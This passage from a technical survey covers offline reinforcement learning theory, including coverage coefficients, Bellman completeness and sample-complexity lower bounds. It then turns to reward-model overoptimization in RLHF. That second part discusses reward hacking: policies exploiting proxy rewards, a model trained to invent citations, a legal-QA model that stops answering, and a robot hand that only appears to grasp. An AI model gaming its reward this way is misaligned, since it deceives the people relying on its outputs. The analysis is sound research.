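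The function class does not cause the difficulty, since it satisfies both realizability and a form of Bellman completeness, and log|F| is only H · log|A|, or about 17 in this example. The choice of data does not cause it either, because the bound also applies to a learner that explores the tree freely. A log that followed the best path many times would make the problem easier, but nobody could plan such a log without already knowing the path.

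Other environments have just as many states but a small coefficient. In Chen and Jiang's main example, a robot sees an enormous number of possible camera images, but each comes from one of a few grid cells, and only the cell affects what happens next. In a hospital, billions of combinations of monitor readings might similarly come from 50 underlying conditions. A log could contain equal amounts of data from 50 policies, one chosen for each condition because it produces that condition most often, with the final action chosen at random from four treatments. No policy could then reach a condition more than 50 times as often as the log does, and each condition produces readings with the same probabilities under every policy. The random choice of treatment adds a factor of at most four, so every density ratio is at most 50 × 4 = 200.

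The bound of d|A| for low-rank environments has a similar explanation. The state distributions of all policies lie in a d-dimensional space. Jiang and Xie describe how d policies can be chosen so that every other policy's distribution is a combination of theirs with weights between −1 and 1. An equal mixture of these d distributions therefore keeps the state ratios at d or less. Taking random actions multiplies the bound by |A|.

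### Why algorithms ask for more than realizability

Reinforcement learning can fail even when the log covers every policy, the data is unlimited, and the function class contains the true value function. In supervised learning, the equivalent conditions would be enough. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which fitted-Q evaluation diverges even though its one-feature linear class contains the true value function.

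Two states are enough to show how. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The class contains every function that assigns θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Half of the log comes from each state. In each round, the algorithm sets a target of 2γθ for both states, and the least-squares fit to those targets is

θ_new = 1.2 · γ · θ.

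With γ = 0.99, θ grows by 19% a round. Starting from 1, it reaches about 30 million after 100 rounds.

The class contains the true value function but not the targets, which assign the same value to both states. Bellman completeness would rule this out, but it is awkward to work with because adding functions to a class can destroy it, though doing so never destroys realizability. In this example, the class containing only the zero function is complete, and adding the other functions makes it incomplete.

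LSTDQ, a different algorithm, avoids this failure unless γ = 5/6. It solves directly for the weight that the update leaves unchanged, which here means solving (2.5 − 3γ)θ = 0. For any other γ, the only solution is θ = 0. The example therefore shows a weakness of fitted-Q evaluation, but leaves open whether some algorithm could always succeed with realizability and good coverage alone.

Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can learn efficiently given only good coverage and a function class that contains the optimal value function. They didn't prove it, but they worked out what a proof would need. The hard problem must have many states, because with few states a learner can estimate enough about each one. It must also come from a family of possible environments so large that even the logarithm of its size is large, because a learner given a list of those environments needs only an amount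 of data proportional to the concentrability coefficient times that logarithm.

### A log with too many kinds of patient

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* with an example of this kind. In a hospital version, doctors make one decision when a patient arrives. The standard treatment leads to an outcome worth 3/8 of a point per hour. The new treatment first puts the patient into one of very many intermediate profiles, drawn at random from those the treatment can reach. The patient then stays permanently in either a good outcome, worth 1 point per hour, or a poor one, worth 0.

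The log also contains patients whose profiles neither treatment can produce, perhaps because they came from another hospital. They end up in the poor outcome or in a third outcome, whose worth the log doesn't show. Nothing in a record says whether a profile is reachable. The hospital is in one of two worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profiles that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
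| Chance of the good outcome from a reachable profile | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from an unreachable profile | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Hourly worth of the third outcome | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better treatment | standard | new |

In both worlds, 1/8 of the logged profiles lead to the good outcome, 3/8 to the third and 1/2 to the poor one, so a learner can't use these totals to identify the world. With γ = 0.99, choosing the wrong treatment loses about 12 points out of 100, so a learner that can't tell the worlds apart loses at least 6 points on average in one of them.

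The log consists of separate transitions. One record may show that the new treatment led to a certain profile, and another may show what followed that profile, but the two records are useful together only if their profiles match. With S possible profiles and n records, Foster and colleagues' data distribution gives about n²/(32S) matching pairs on average. For a billion profiles, that is 0.003 pairs in a log of 10,000 records, and it takes about 180,000 records to expect one pair. If a profile consists of 20 measurements with ten levels each, it takes about 57 billion records.

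Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. This bound is weaker than the match count suggests, but it also grows without limit as S increases. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, however large S is. The function class has only two members, one for each world, and contains the value function of every policy.

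They call the cause over-coverage. A concentrability coefficient gets worse when the log lacks something a policy visits, but records of states that no policy visits barely affect it. Here those extra records make the two worlds hard to tell apart. If all the logged profiles were reachable, the outcomes of a hundred patients would nearly settle which world the data came from, since about 25 would be good in world 1 and about 50 in world 2. An online learner could find out just as quickly by giving the new treatment to a hundred patients.

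The usual methods fail because they can miss Bellman errors that cancel out across the log. Suppose the hospital is in world 1. Ignoring discount factors, the value function that would be correct in world 2 values every profile at 1/2. Its one-step Bellman targets are 1/4 for reachable profiles and 3/4 for unreachable ones, because it wrongly values the third outcome at 1. These targets average 1/2 over the log, so a regression that cannot separate the two kinds of profile detects no error. But the new treatment leads only to reachable profiles, which the function overrates by 1/4.

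The world 1 function looks equally consistent in world 2. A pessimistic learner would keep both functions, take the lower estimate for the new treatment, and choose the standard treatment. That is a mistake in world 2, even though the log covers the new treatment.

Bellman completeness would require the class to contain the function that is 1/4 on reachable profiles and 3/4 on the others. Since any half of the profiles might be the reachable half, the class would need a separate function for each possibility, and log|F| would grow in proportion to S. Guarantees based on completeness would still hold, but the amount of data they require grows with log|F|. Completeness therefore makes the problem easy only if the hospital already knows a lot about which profiles are reachable.

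The example depends on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the targets contain no noise, and Foster and colleagues note that realizability and bounded concentrability are then enough. They also cite a 2021 result by Xie and Jiang that realizability is enough under a stronger coverage condition, which bounds P(s′ | s, a)/μ(s′) for every possible transition. The log in the example violates this condition because it has no records that start in the third outcome.

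One might object that real logs don't contain states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues' second theorem answers this with a log that comes from a mixture of policies, where some states are common in the log but rare at the times that matter. The number of records needed is then at least on the order of the smallest of

S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)),

where C is the limit on the coefficient. This result says little about well-covered problems. At C = 64, the middle term is only 4, and it doesn't reach a million until C is about 640.

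### Do whole trajectories help?

Whole trajectories would solve the first hospital example, because doctors could follow each patient from the new treatment to the outcome. Even the log in the second theorem shows only the first two steps of each run. But Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that complete trajectories from a single logging policy are not always enough for policy evaluation, where the learner only has to estimate the return of a given policy. In their example, the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with H, even though every policy's coefficient is at most of order H³ and a small function class contains the target policy's value function.

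Jia and colleagues' explanation starts with states that no function in the class distinguishes. When there are so many states that each appears at most once in the log, a learner cannot tell these states apart, and the best it can do is merge them. Merging produces a smaller process whose transition probabilities are averages over the log. Jia and colleagues show that the difficulty of evaluation depends on the concentrability coefficient of this merged process, which can be far larger than that of the original.

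In the first hospital example, merging the profiles makes it look as if 3/8 of patients on the new treatment reach the third outcome, although none of them do. Since the log has no records that start there, the merged coefficient is infinite, while the ordinary one is at most 16. In the example with trajectories, the merged coefficient is exponential in H. (Che lists this result under single-policy coverage, but it is stronger than that, because the log covers every policy.)

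Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, reached a positive result under a different assumption. They require the value function of every policy whose choices depend only on the current state to be linear in d known features. With bounded all-policy coverage and complete trajectories, a learner can then come within ε of the optimal return using about

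C⁴ · H⁷ · d⁴ / ε²

trajectories, where C is the all-policy coefficient, whatever the number of states.

The method relies on states where the choice of action hardly matters. If a learner skips these states, the remaining process is approximately a linear Markov decision process, for which good algorithms exist. To skip them, the learner must know what rewards a patient collected in the skipped states and which state the patient reached afterwards, and only a trajectory shows this. In the hospital example, both actions have the same effect in every profile, so the method would skip the profiles and connect the first decision directly to the outcome.

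Both papers assume complete trajectories and coverage of every policy. Jia and colleagues assume only that the function class contains the target policy's value function, while Tkachuk and colleagues assume it contains every policy's value function. Jia and colleagues also study evaluating a policy rather than finding a good one, but Tkachuk and colleagues expect evaluation to be no harder, so the difference in task probably doesn't explain the contrast between the results. Neither result covers finding a good policy when only the optimal policy's value function is assumed to be in the class.

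The positive result is also far from practical. With ten steps, ten features, C = 2 and an allowed loss of 1 point out of 10, the formula gives 1.6 trillion trajectories. Nobody has shown that the method is computationally efficient, either.

### Linear features and growing errors

In ordinary regression, data that vary in every feature direction are enough to estimate a linear function everywhere. Wang, Foster and Kakade showed in 2020, in a result described by Foster and colleagues, that this is not true over many steps. In their example, the true value functions are linear and the log has the best possible feature coverage, with the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance at least 1/d for features of length at most 1. The amount of data needed still grows exponentially with the horizon.

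A simplified example with one feature x, between 0 and 1, shows how errors can grow. A process runs for 20 steps, and the value of the target policy at step h is θ_h · x. The log contains only pairs with x = 0.5, and each of these leads to a state where the policy's next choice has x = 1. Logged pairs earn no reward until the last step. (The pairs with x = 1 earn rewards of their own, which the log doesn't show.) A logged pair is therefore worth what follows it:

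0.5 · θ_h = θ_{h+1}, so θ_h = 2 · θ_{h+1}.

Any error in the last weight doubles at each earlier step, so after 19 steps it is about 524,000 times as large. If the policy's true return is 1, the average reward in the last-step records is about one millionth. The learner needs about a trillion records to distinguish that from zero when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

Bellman completeness rules out this doubling because it requires the one-step update of every linear function to be linear too. If pairs with x = 0.5 led to x = 1, pairs with x = 1 would have to lead to x = 2, which is outside the allowed range. So the next feature can't be larger on average than the current one, and errors don't grow as they pass backwards. The feature-based coverage measures rely on the same condition.

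The density ratio in this example is infinite because the policy uses state-action pairs that are missing from the logged data. Foster and colleagues accordingly say that feature coverage can permit under-coverage, which is the opposite of the problem in their own example. They also report a result by Amortila and colleagues showing that, in a problem with two states, even infinite data with feature coverage does not determine the optimal policy.

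*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves such bounds for linear value functions, even when the learner has the best data distribution for the class of problems and observes exact rewards and transitions. But no distribution can satisfy concentrability in those problems, as Foster and colleagues note, so the bounds, like the tree, show how hard learning can be when coverage is missing.

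### Assuming density ratios instead

Completeness is useful because it corrects for noise in squared Bellman errors. Jiang and Xie describe methods that avoid squaring altogether. They use a second class of functions, W, whose members w assign a weight to each state-action pair, and they compute

average over the log of w(s, a) · [f(s, a) − r − γ · f(s′, π)].

If w is the density ratio of π, this equals the average Bellman error over the policy's own visits. Noise in the next state averages out because the errors are not squared. In world 1 of the hospital example, the correct weights for the new treatment, relative to the logged profiles, are 2 on reachable profiles and 0 on the others. With these weights, the average would show the overestimate of 1/4 that is not visible in the unweighted average.

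Zhan and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to find a policy, as Jiang and Xie recount. They assume that one class contains the optimal value function and another contains the optimal policy's density ratio. Their method solves for both together, as the two halves of a linear program, and requires the log to cover only the optimal policy. It also requires strong regularization to exclude degenerate solutions. The data required grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the loss, so halving the loss takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate. Faster methods generally add further assumptions.

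Foster and colleagues' lower bound still applies when we use density ratios. In their example, a class guaranteed to contain the right weights would need a different function for every possible set of reachable profiles, so the logarithm of its size would again grow with S. Density ratios are a useful alternative when someone knows more about which states a policy visits than about how value functions change under Bellman updates.

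### One label for a whole trajectory

The results above assume that the log includes a reward after every action. Many logs contain only a final outcome, such as whether a patient recovered or a proof was correct. The learner then has to infer which actions contributed to that outcome, and how hard this is depends on how the outcome label combines the results of the individual steps.

Suppose that A is the correct decision at every step in the one-state process with ten coin-toss actions. Always picking A has a density ratio of only 2, but its trajectory coverage is much worse, since only one logged run in 1,024 consists of ten As. If the label counts the correct decisions, the learner can compare runs that chose A at a given step with runs that chose B. Their labels differ by 1 on average, and with 100 runs the standard error of that difference is about 0.3, so 100 runs are usually enough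 to identify all ten correct decisions. If the label is 1 only when all ten decisions are correct, and 0 otherwise, all 100 labels will probably be 0.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove general versions of both cases. When the average label equals the sum of the step rewards, their algorithm, OPAC, fits a reward model to the labels and optimizes a policy pessimistically. It needs about

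H⁴ · C / ε²

trajectories, where C is the largest density ratio of the optimal policy at any step. For 24 steps, C = 2 and an allowed loss of 2.4 points out of 24, this gives about 115,000 hospital stays, apart from constants and logarithms. Ren and Xie put the cost of having only one label at one extra factor of H.

The amount of data needed can depend on state-action coverage because of the Markov property. Given the state at some step, what happens before and after it are independent. If a reward model accurately predicts the total rewards of logged runs, its summed errors before and after that state must each be nearly constant across runs that pass through it, or some predicted totals would be inaccurate. The model may assign reward to the wrong step, but such errors largely cancel over a whole run, including runs that combine logged actions in new ways.

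This guarantee requires a class of reward functions that contains the true step rewards, and Bellman completeness for every reward function in that class. Ren and Xie also prove that H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary, up to a constant, but only for problems where C is at most 2, so their lower bound confirms the dependence on the horizon but doesn't show that the number of trajectories must grow with C. OPAC also works with data on which of two trajectories a person preferred, with the same dependence on H and C apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

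Ren and Xie prove that when the label is 1 only if every step succeeds, any learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and a constant C. For 24 steps, that is almost 17 million. Trajectory coverage also grows exponentially with the horizon in the ten-decision example. Other ways of combining step rewards can fall between these extremes. For some of them, Ren and Xie give guarantees that depend on how much of a difference between two reward functions shows up in the label, and how much remains after a Bellman update.

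### Assumptions and what they allow

In the table, "feasible" means the data needed grows at most polynomially with the horizon, the coverage coefficient and 1/ε, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

| What the function class contains | Data | What a learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value function and one-step updates | Any log of a complete tree | Needs exponentially many samples in H (Chen and Jiang) |
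| A Bellman-complete set of functions | All-policy coverage | Finding a good policy is feasible (Chen and Jiang) |
| Every policy's value function | All-policy coverage, separate transitions | Data needed grows with the number of states (Foster and colleagues) |
| Every policy's value function, linear in known features | All-policy coverage, whole trajectories | Finding a good policy is feasible (Tkachuk and colleagues) |
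| Only the target policy's value function | All-policy coverage, whole trajectories | Evaluation needs exponentially many trajectories in H (Jia and colleagues) |
| Linear value functions, without completeness | Feature coverage only | Evaluation needs exponentially many samples in H (Wang, Foster and Kakade) |
| Optimal value function and optimal density ratio | Single-policy coverage | Finding a good policy is feasible, at a rate of 1/ε⁶ (Zhan and colleagues) |
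| True step rewards and a Bellman-complete set of functions | Single-policy coverage, one label that sums the rewards | Finding a good policy is feasible (Ren and Xie) |
| True step rewards | Single-policy coverage, one label for success at every step | May need 2^H trajectories (Ren and Xie) |

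## Is reward-model overoptimization the same problem?

In overoptimization, also called reward hacking, a reward model's score rises while true quality falls. This is largely the problem of policy-induced shift if the reward model misjudges responses that were rare in its training data. If the labels themselves favor the wrong responses, the problem is different, and coverage and pessimism don't help.

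### Preference data as a log

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on responses that people wrote, which gives the reference policy π_ref. They then sample responses to many prompts, ask people which of two responses is better, and train a reward model on those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from the reward model, usually minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref. Liu and colleagues explain that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

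Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If responses y and y′ to a prompt x have true qualities r(x, y) and r(x, y′), a person prefers y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning. Maximum-likelihood training finds the reward function r̂ that makes the observed choices most probable. The choices depend only on differences in quality, so we can't infer absolute quality from comparisons.

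The parts of this process correspond to the parts of an offline learning problem:

| Offline learning | RLHF |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Whole response |
| Logging policy | The model that wrote the compared responses, often π_ref |
| Log | The compared pairs and people's choices |
| Value estimate | Reward model |
| Density ratio | Probability of a response under the new policy, divided by its probability under π_ref |

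Each response ends the episode, so this is a contextual bandit, and errors have no later steps to pass through. The telescoping identity becomes

(average score of π) − (average true quality of π) = average of r̂ − r over π's own responses,

and Bellman completeness no longer matters. (An agent that acts over many turns still faces a full decision process.)

However, the bandit form treats a whole response as one action, which hides a long horizon. If a policy makes each of a response's 200 tokens (word pieces) 10% more likely than π_ref does, the whole response becomes about 190 million times as likely. If each token counts as an action, every sequence of tokens leads to a different state, as in the complete tree that no log can cover. A reward model is useful only because it generalizes from the responses in its human comparison data to others with similar features.

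*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the coverage theory directly to reward-model overoptimization. Its coverage coefficient is the density ratio averaged over the policy's own responses, which is the second moment in the earlier table of measures. As before, a greedy learner generally needs all-policy coverage, while a pessimistic one needs only single-policy coverage.

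### How overoptimization differs from overfitting

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) distinguishes overoptimization from reward overfitting, in which the reward model's error on held-out comparisons starts to rise, sometimes after a single pass through the data.

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons detects overfitting, but those comparisons include few of the responses that an optimized policy will write. The reward model that overrated invented citations was not overfitted, since it was accurate on held-out responses, but a policy that maximized its score would invent citations every time.

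Huang and colleagues call overoptimization a counterfactual phenomenon, since the data don't show what people would have said about responses they never saw. They note that collecting new feedback during training reduces overoptimization, and they ask whether the preference data lack the necessary information or current algorithms use the data badly. Offline theory suggests that the algorithms are at least part of the problem, because a pessimistic learner can succeed on the same data where a greedy one fails.

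### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures overoptimization using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because human labels would have cost too much. Coste and colleagues later did the same. Gao and colleagues' gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

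They optimized with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. For best-of-n, this divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

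The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

- **Best-of-n:** d · (α − β · d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets the gain from optimization, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull the gold score down. By calculus, the peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give.)

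β fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't change it. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

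Labelling errors cannot explain the fall in gold score, because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality. The proxy reward models must have failed to reproduce the gold scores on the responses that optimization selected, which is the same problem an offline learner faces.

Selecting for random noise is probably not the main reason true quality declines. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Each extra point of proxy score then adds 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points of true quality on average. The proxy overestimates the quality of the chosen responses, but their average quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy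 may keep rewarding length after answers have become too long. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also cause a decline.

Coverage theory explains why quality can fall, but these reward models generalized far better than it guarantees. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, and the second moment of its density ratio is about n/2. For a proxy with a mean squared error of 0.01 on the logged data, the change-of-measure bound allows an average error of 0.23 at n = 10 and 2.2 at n = 1,000. Between 6 and 10 nats of KL divergence, this bound grows more than sevenfold, while the term that lowers the gold score in the fitted curve, β times the KL divergence, grows by only two-thirds.

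Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, so that the log ratio of its probabilities to those of π_ref acts as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of such methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

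### How much improvement can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one for a policy that is given M comparisons and may move at most K nats from π_ref.

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The choice of which pairs to compare doesn't depend on quality, and neither does π_ref's choice of response. For any policy that uses the comparisons,

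average gain over π_ref ≤ σ · sqrt(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain once from the KL budget and once from the data:

- **KL budget:** Under π_ref, the quality of the chosen response averages μ with a standard deviation of at most σ. A standard inequality says that a policy K nats away can raise this average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The best choice, t = sqrt(2K)/σ, gives σ · sqrt(2K).
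- **Data:** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons say nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those yields μ on average. The policy can at best find the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which exceeds μ by at most σ · sqrt(2 · log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

If developers pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, they obtain a full ranking. When K and M are large, the achievable gain is then within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels don't change this result.

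With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K in line with log(pM), which rises from about 8 to 10.3 nats in this example, so each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimization. The advice gives a rate rather than an exact budget because developers can't easily measure p, which represents how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

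The theory explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls. The reward estimate in the proof is a response's expected quality given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets the average, μ. With this estimate, the expected score equals the expected quality for every policy, and a larger KL budget never lowers expected quality. Quality can fall only if the reward model overrates some responses.

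Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, and their smallest covered only two prompts. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, they recorded the highest average gold score that optimization against each proxy could reach. They optimized with best-of-n and with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to favour those with high proxy scores.

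With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak scores. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. On the noise-free data, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M only for the two larger proxies. The evidence that peak scores grow very slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

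The fits describe the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on K rests mainly on the theory. In that theory, comparisons provide no information about responses that weren't compared, but in the experiment all the gains came from generalizing to new responses. The study also used no human labels and trained no policies.

### Why rarely compared responses win

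Zhu and colleagues use a bandit with three responses to show how a reward model comes to overrate a response. Response 1 has a true quality of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true quality of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but only one of responses 1 and 3.

Response 1 should win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with response 2, which gives it an estimated lead of about 1, the correct value. But response 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood puts it infinitely far ahead of response 1, because raising its score always makes the observed win more probable and there are no losses to offset this. A policy that picks the highest score then picks response 3 and gets one point less reward than it would have with response 1. If response 3 loses instead, its estimated score is far too low, but this does no harm because the policy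 wouldn't have picked it anyway.

With ten such responses, each compared once with response 1, the chance that at least one wins is 96%. A language model can write an enormous number of rare responses. In the example, the problem persists as the dataset grows because the rare pair's share of comparisons shrinks. If each pair's share stayed fixed, maximum likelihood would eventually get the scores right.

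The same bandit can reproduce the rise and fall in quality. Reward model training normally stops before any score becomes infinite, so suppose the scores are 1, 0 and 4, and π_ref chooses the three responses with probabilities 49.9%, 50% and 0.1%. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each probability by exp(λ · score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimization.

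| λ | Average score | True quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 0.06 | 6.3 |

Mild optimization mostly moves probability from response 2 to response 1, both of which are common and correctly scored. Stronger optimization moves it to response 3, which is overrated.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* proposes moving the labels towards the reward model's own predictions after each pass through the data. When a pair has many comparisons, the reward model learns the right preference before the labels change much. A single comparison has little influence on each pass, so its label drifts towards the reward model's initial prediction. A rarely compared response therefore keeps roughly its initial score.

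Pessimism lowers the estimated value of rare responses instead of ignoring them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed it for rewards that are linear in d known features of the prompt and response. With n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weights have an error of order √(d/n) in feature directions where the compared responses often differed, but the error can be much larger in other directions. They construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks like 1/√n.

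The pessimistic method subtracts an elliptical bonus like the one in the dosing example, but calculates it from the differences between compared responses. Its loss relative to a comparator π_c is at most of order

sqrt(d/n) · sqrt( (φ_c − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_c − v) ),

where φ_c is the comparator's average feature vector and Σ is the average of the outer products of the feature differences. Only the comparator's coverage enters the bound. The fixed vector v is there because comparisons reveal only differences. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so without v the bonus would be infinite for both. Setting v to (1, 0) removes that feature, which doesn't affect the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

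Like other elliptical bonuses, this one requires a linear reward. The constant omitted from the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because a comparison with a near-certain winner provides little information. The method may not be directly usable when the whole reward model is a neural network, so developers usually substitute a penalty on distance from π_ref, and their choice of divergence matters.

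### Checking rewards on the policy's own responses

On tasks with known answers, researchers can directly measure the gap between reward and true quality on the policy's own responses. Two studies from 2026 did so with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. The reward was a larger judge model's estimated probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then left it unchanged. They did not give the judge the reference answers, but used them to check all 25,600 responses from training.

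Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the reference answers and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. Because errors can cancel in an average, the judge's probabilities were also compared with actual success rates. They typically differed by 0.074, about half as much as for a judge built on the same underlying model that used ordinary next-token probabilities.

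On problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, with an average reward probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. The harder problems probably caused this, rather than the policy learning to exploit the judge's errors, because the share of wrong answers judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout training. The shift came from the researchers' choice of prompts and would have appeared even with an unchanged policy.

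In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was a deliberately superficial formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. They also tracked a true reward (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer), which stayed near zero.

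That line stayed flat even as accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, because a model averages zero whether it answers at random or never answers. The share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9% over the same period. The 256-token limit may have cut off many answers, since the formula rewarded length beyond that limit and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell this apart from a learned tendency not to answer. When the trained model answered, it was right 66% of the time, but about 35 answers are too few to tell us much about whether its legal reasoning had changed.

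The two studies differ in model, task, reward and length of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of calibration. Each main result comes from a single training run of a fairly small model. Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company built the judge. Mathematics answers are also easier to check than most of what people ask language models to write. A run of 100 steps can't rule out a later decline, since Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose before they fell. Still, the mathematics study shows that a learned reward can stay accurate on a policy's own responses during a short run.

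### When the labels reward the wrong thing

The legal model failed because its reward formula measured the wrong things, not because of thin coverage. The formula measured citations, jargon and length directly in every response, however unusual, so it didn't depend on preference data that could be too sparse. Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward for correct answers. They calculate that it would have to be worth more than about 2 points, because a bare "yes" or "no" scored about −1.1 and the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0.

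Human labels can have the same fault. Let g be the quality that the labels reward on average, and r the quality that developers want. The overestimate then has two parts:

average of (r̂ − r) = average of (r̂ − g) + average of (g − r),

with every average taken over the policy's own responses. Coverage and pessimism can limit only r̂ − g, the reward model's error in predicting the labels.

Suppose that half of a million rated responses contain invented citations, which the raters don't check. The raters give these responses 3 points instead of the 0 they deserve, and give honest responses the 2 points they deserve. A policy that always invents citations has a density ratio of only 2. Subtracting the count bonus 5.5/√N gives lower bounds of about 2.99 for invented citations and 1.99 for honest responses. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses to invent citations, and more ratings from the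 same people would only make that choice more certain.

Gao and colleagues describe this mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimization that their gold-model experiments could not capture. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

An intermediate case is a reward model that cannot distinguish real citations from invented ones, although its raters can. This error is part of r̂ − g, so a small density ratio still limits the damage, but more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the error.

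Developers can often tell a coverage failure from a labelling failure by asking the original raters to judge the optimized policy's responses. If the raters score them much lower than the reward model does, the reward model is mispredicting the raters, and new preference data on such responses may help. If the raters agree with the reward model but a careful check of the citations shows that both are wrong, the problem is in the labels, and the developers need raters who can check the citations or another way of measuring quality.

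## Which penalties on leaving the data limit the damage?

Most developers penalize distance from the reference policy instead of subtracting an uncertainty bonus. They train the language model to maximize

(average score of π) − β · (distance of π from π_ref),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. How well this protects against overrated responses depends on how heavily the distance counts rare ones.

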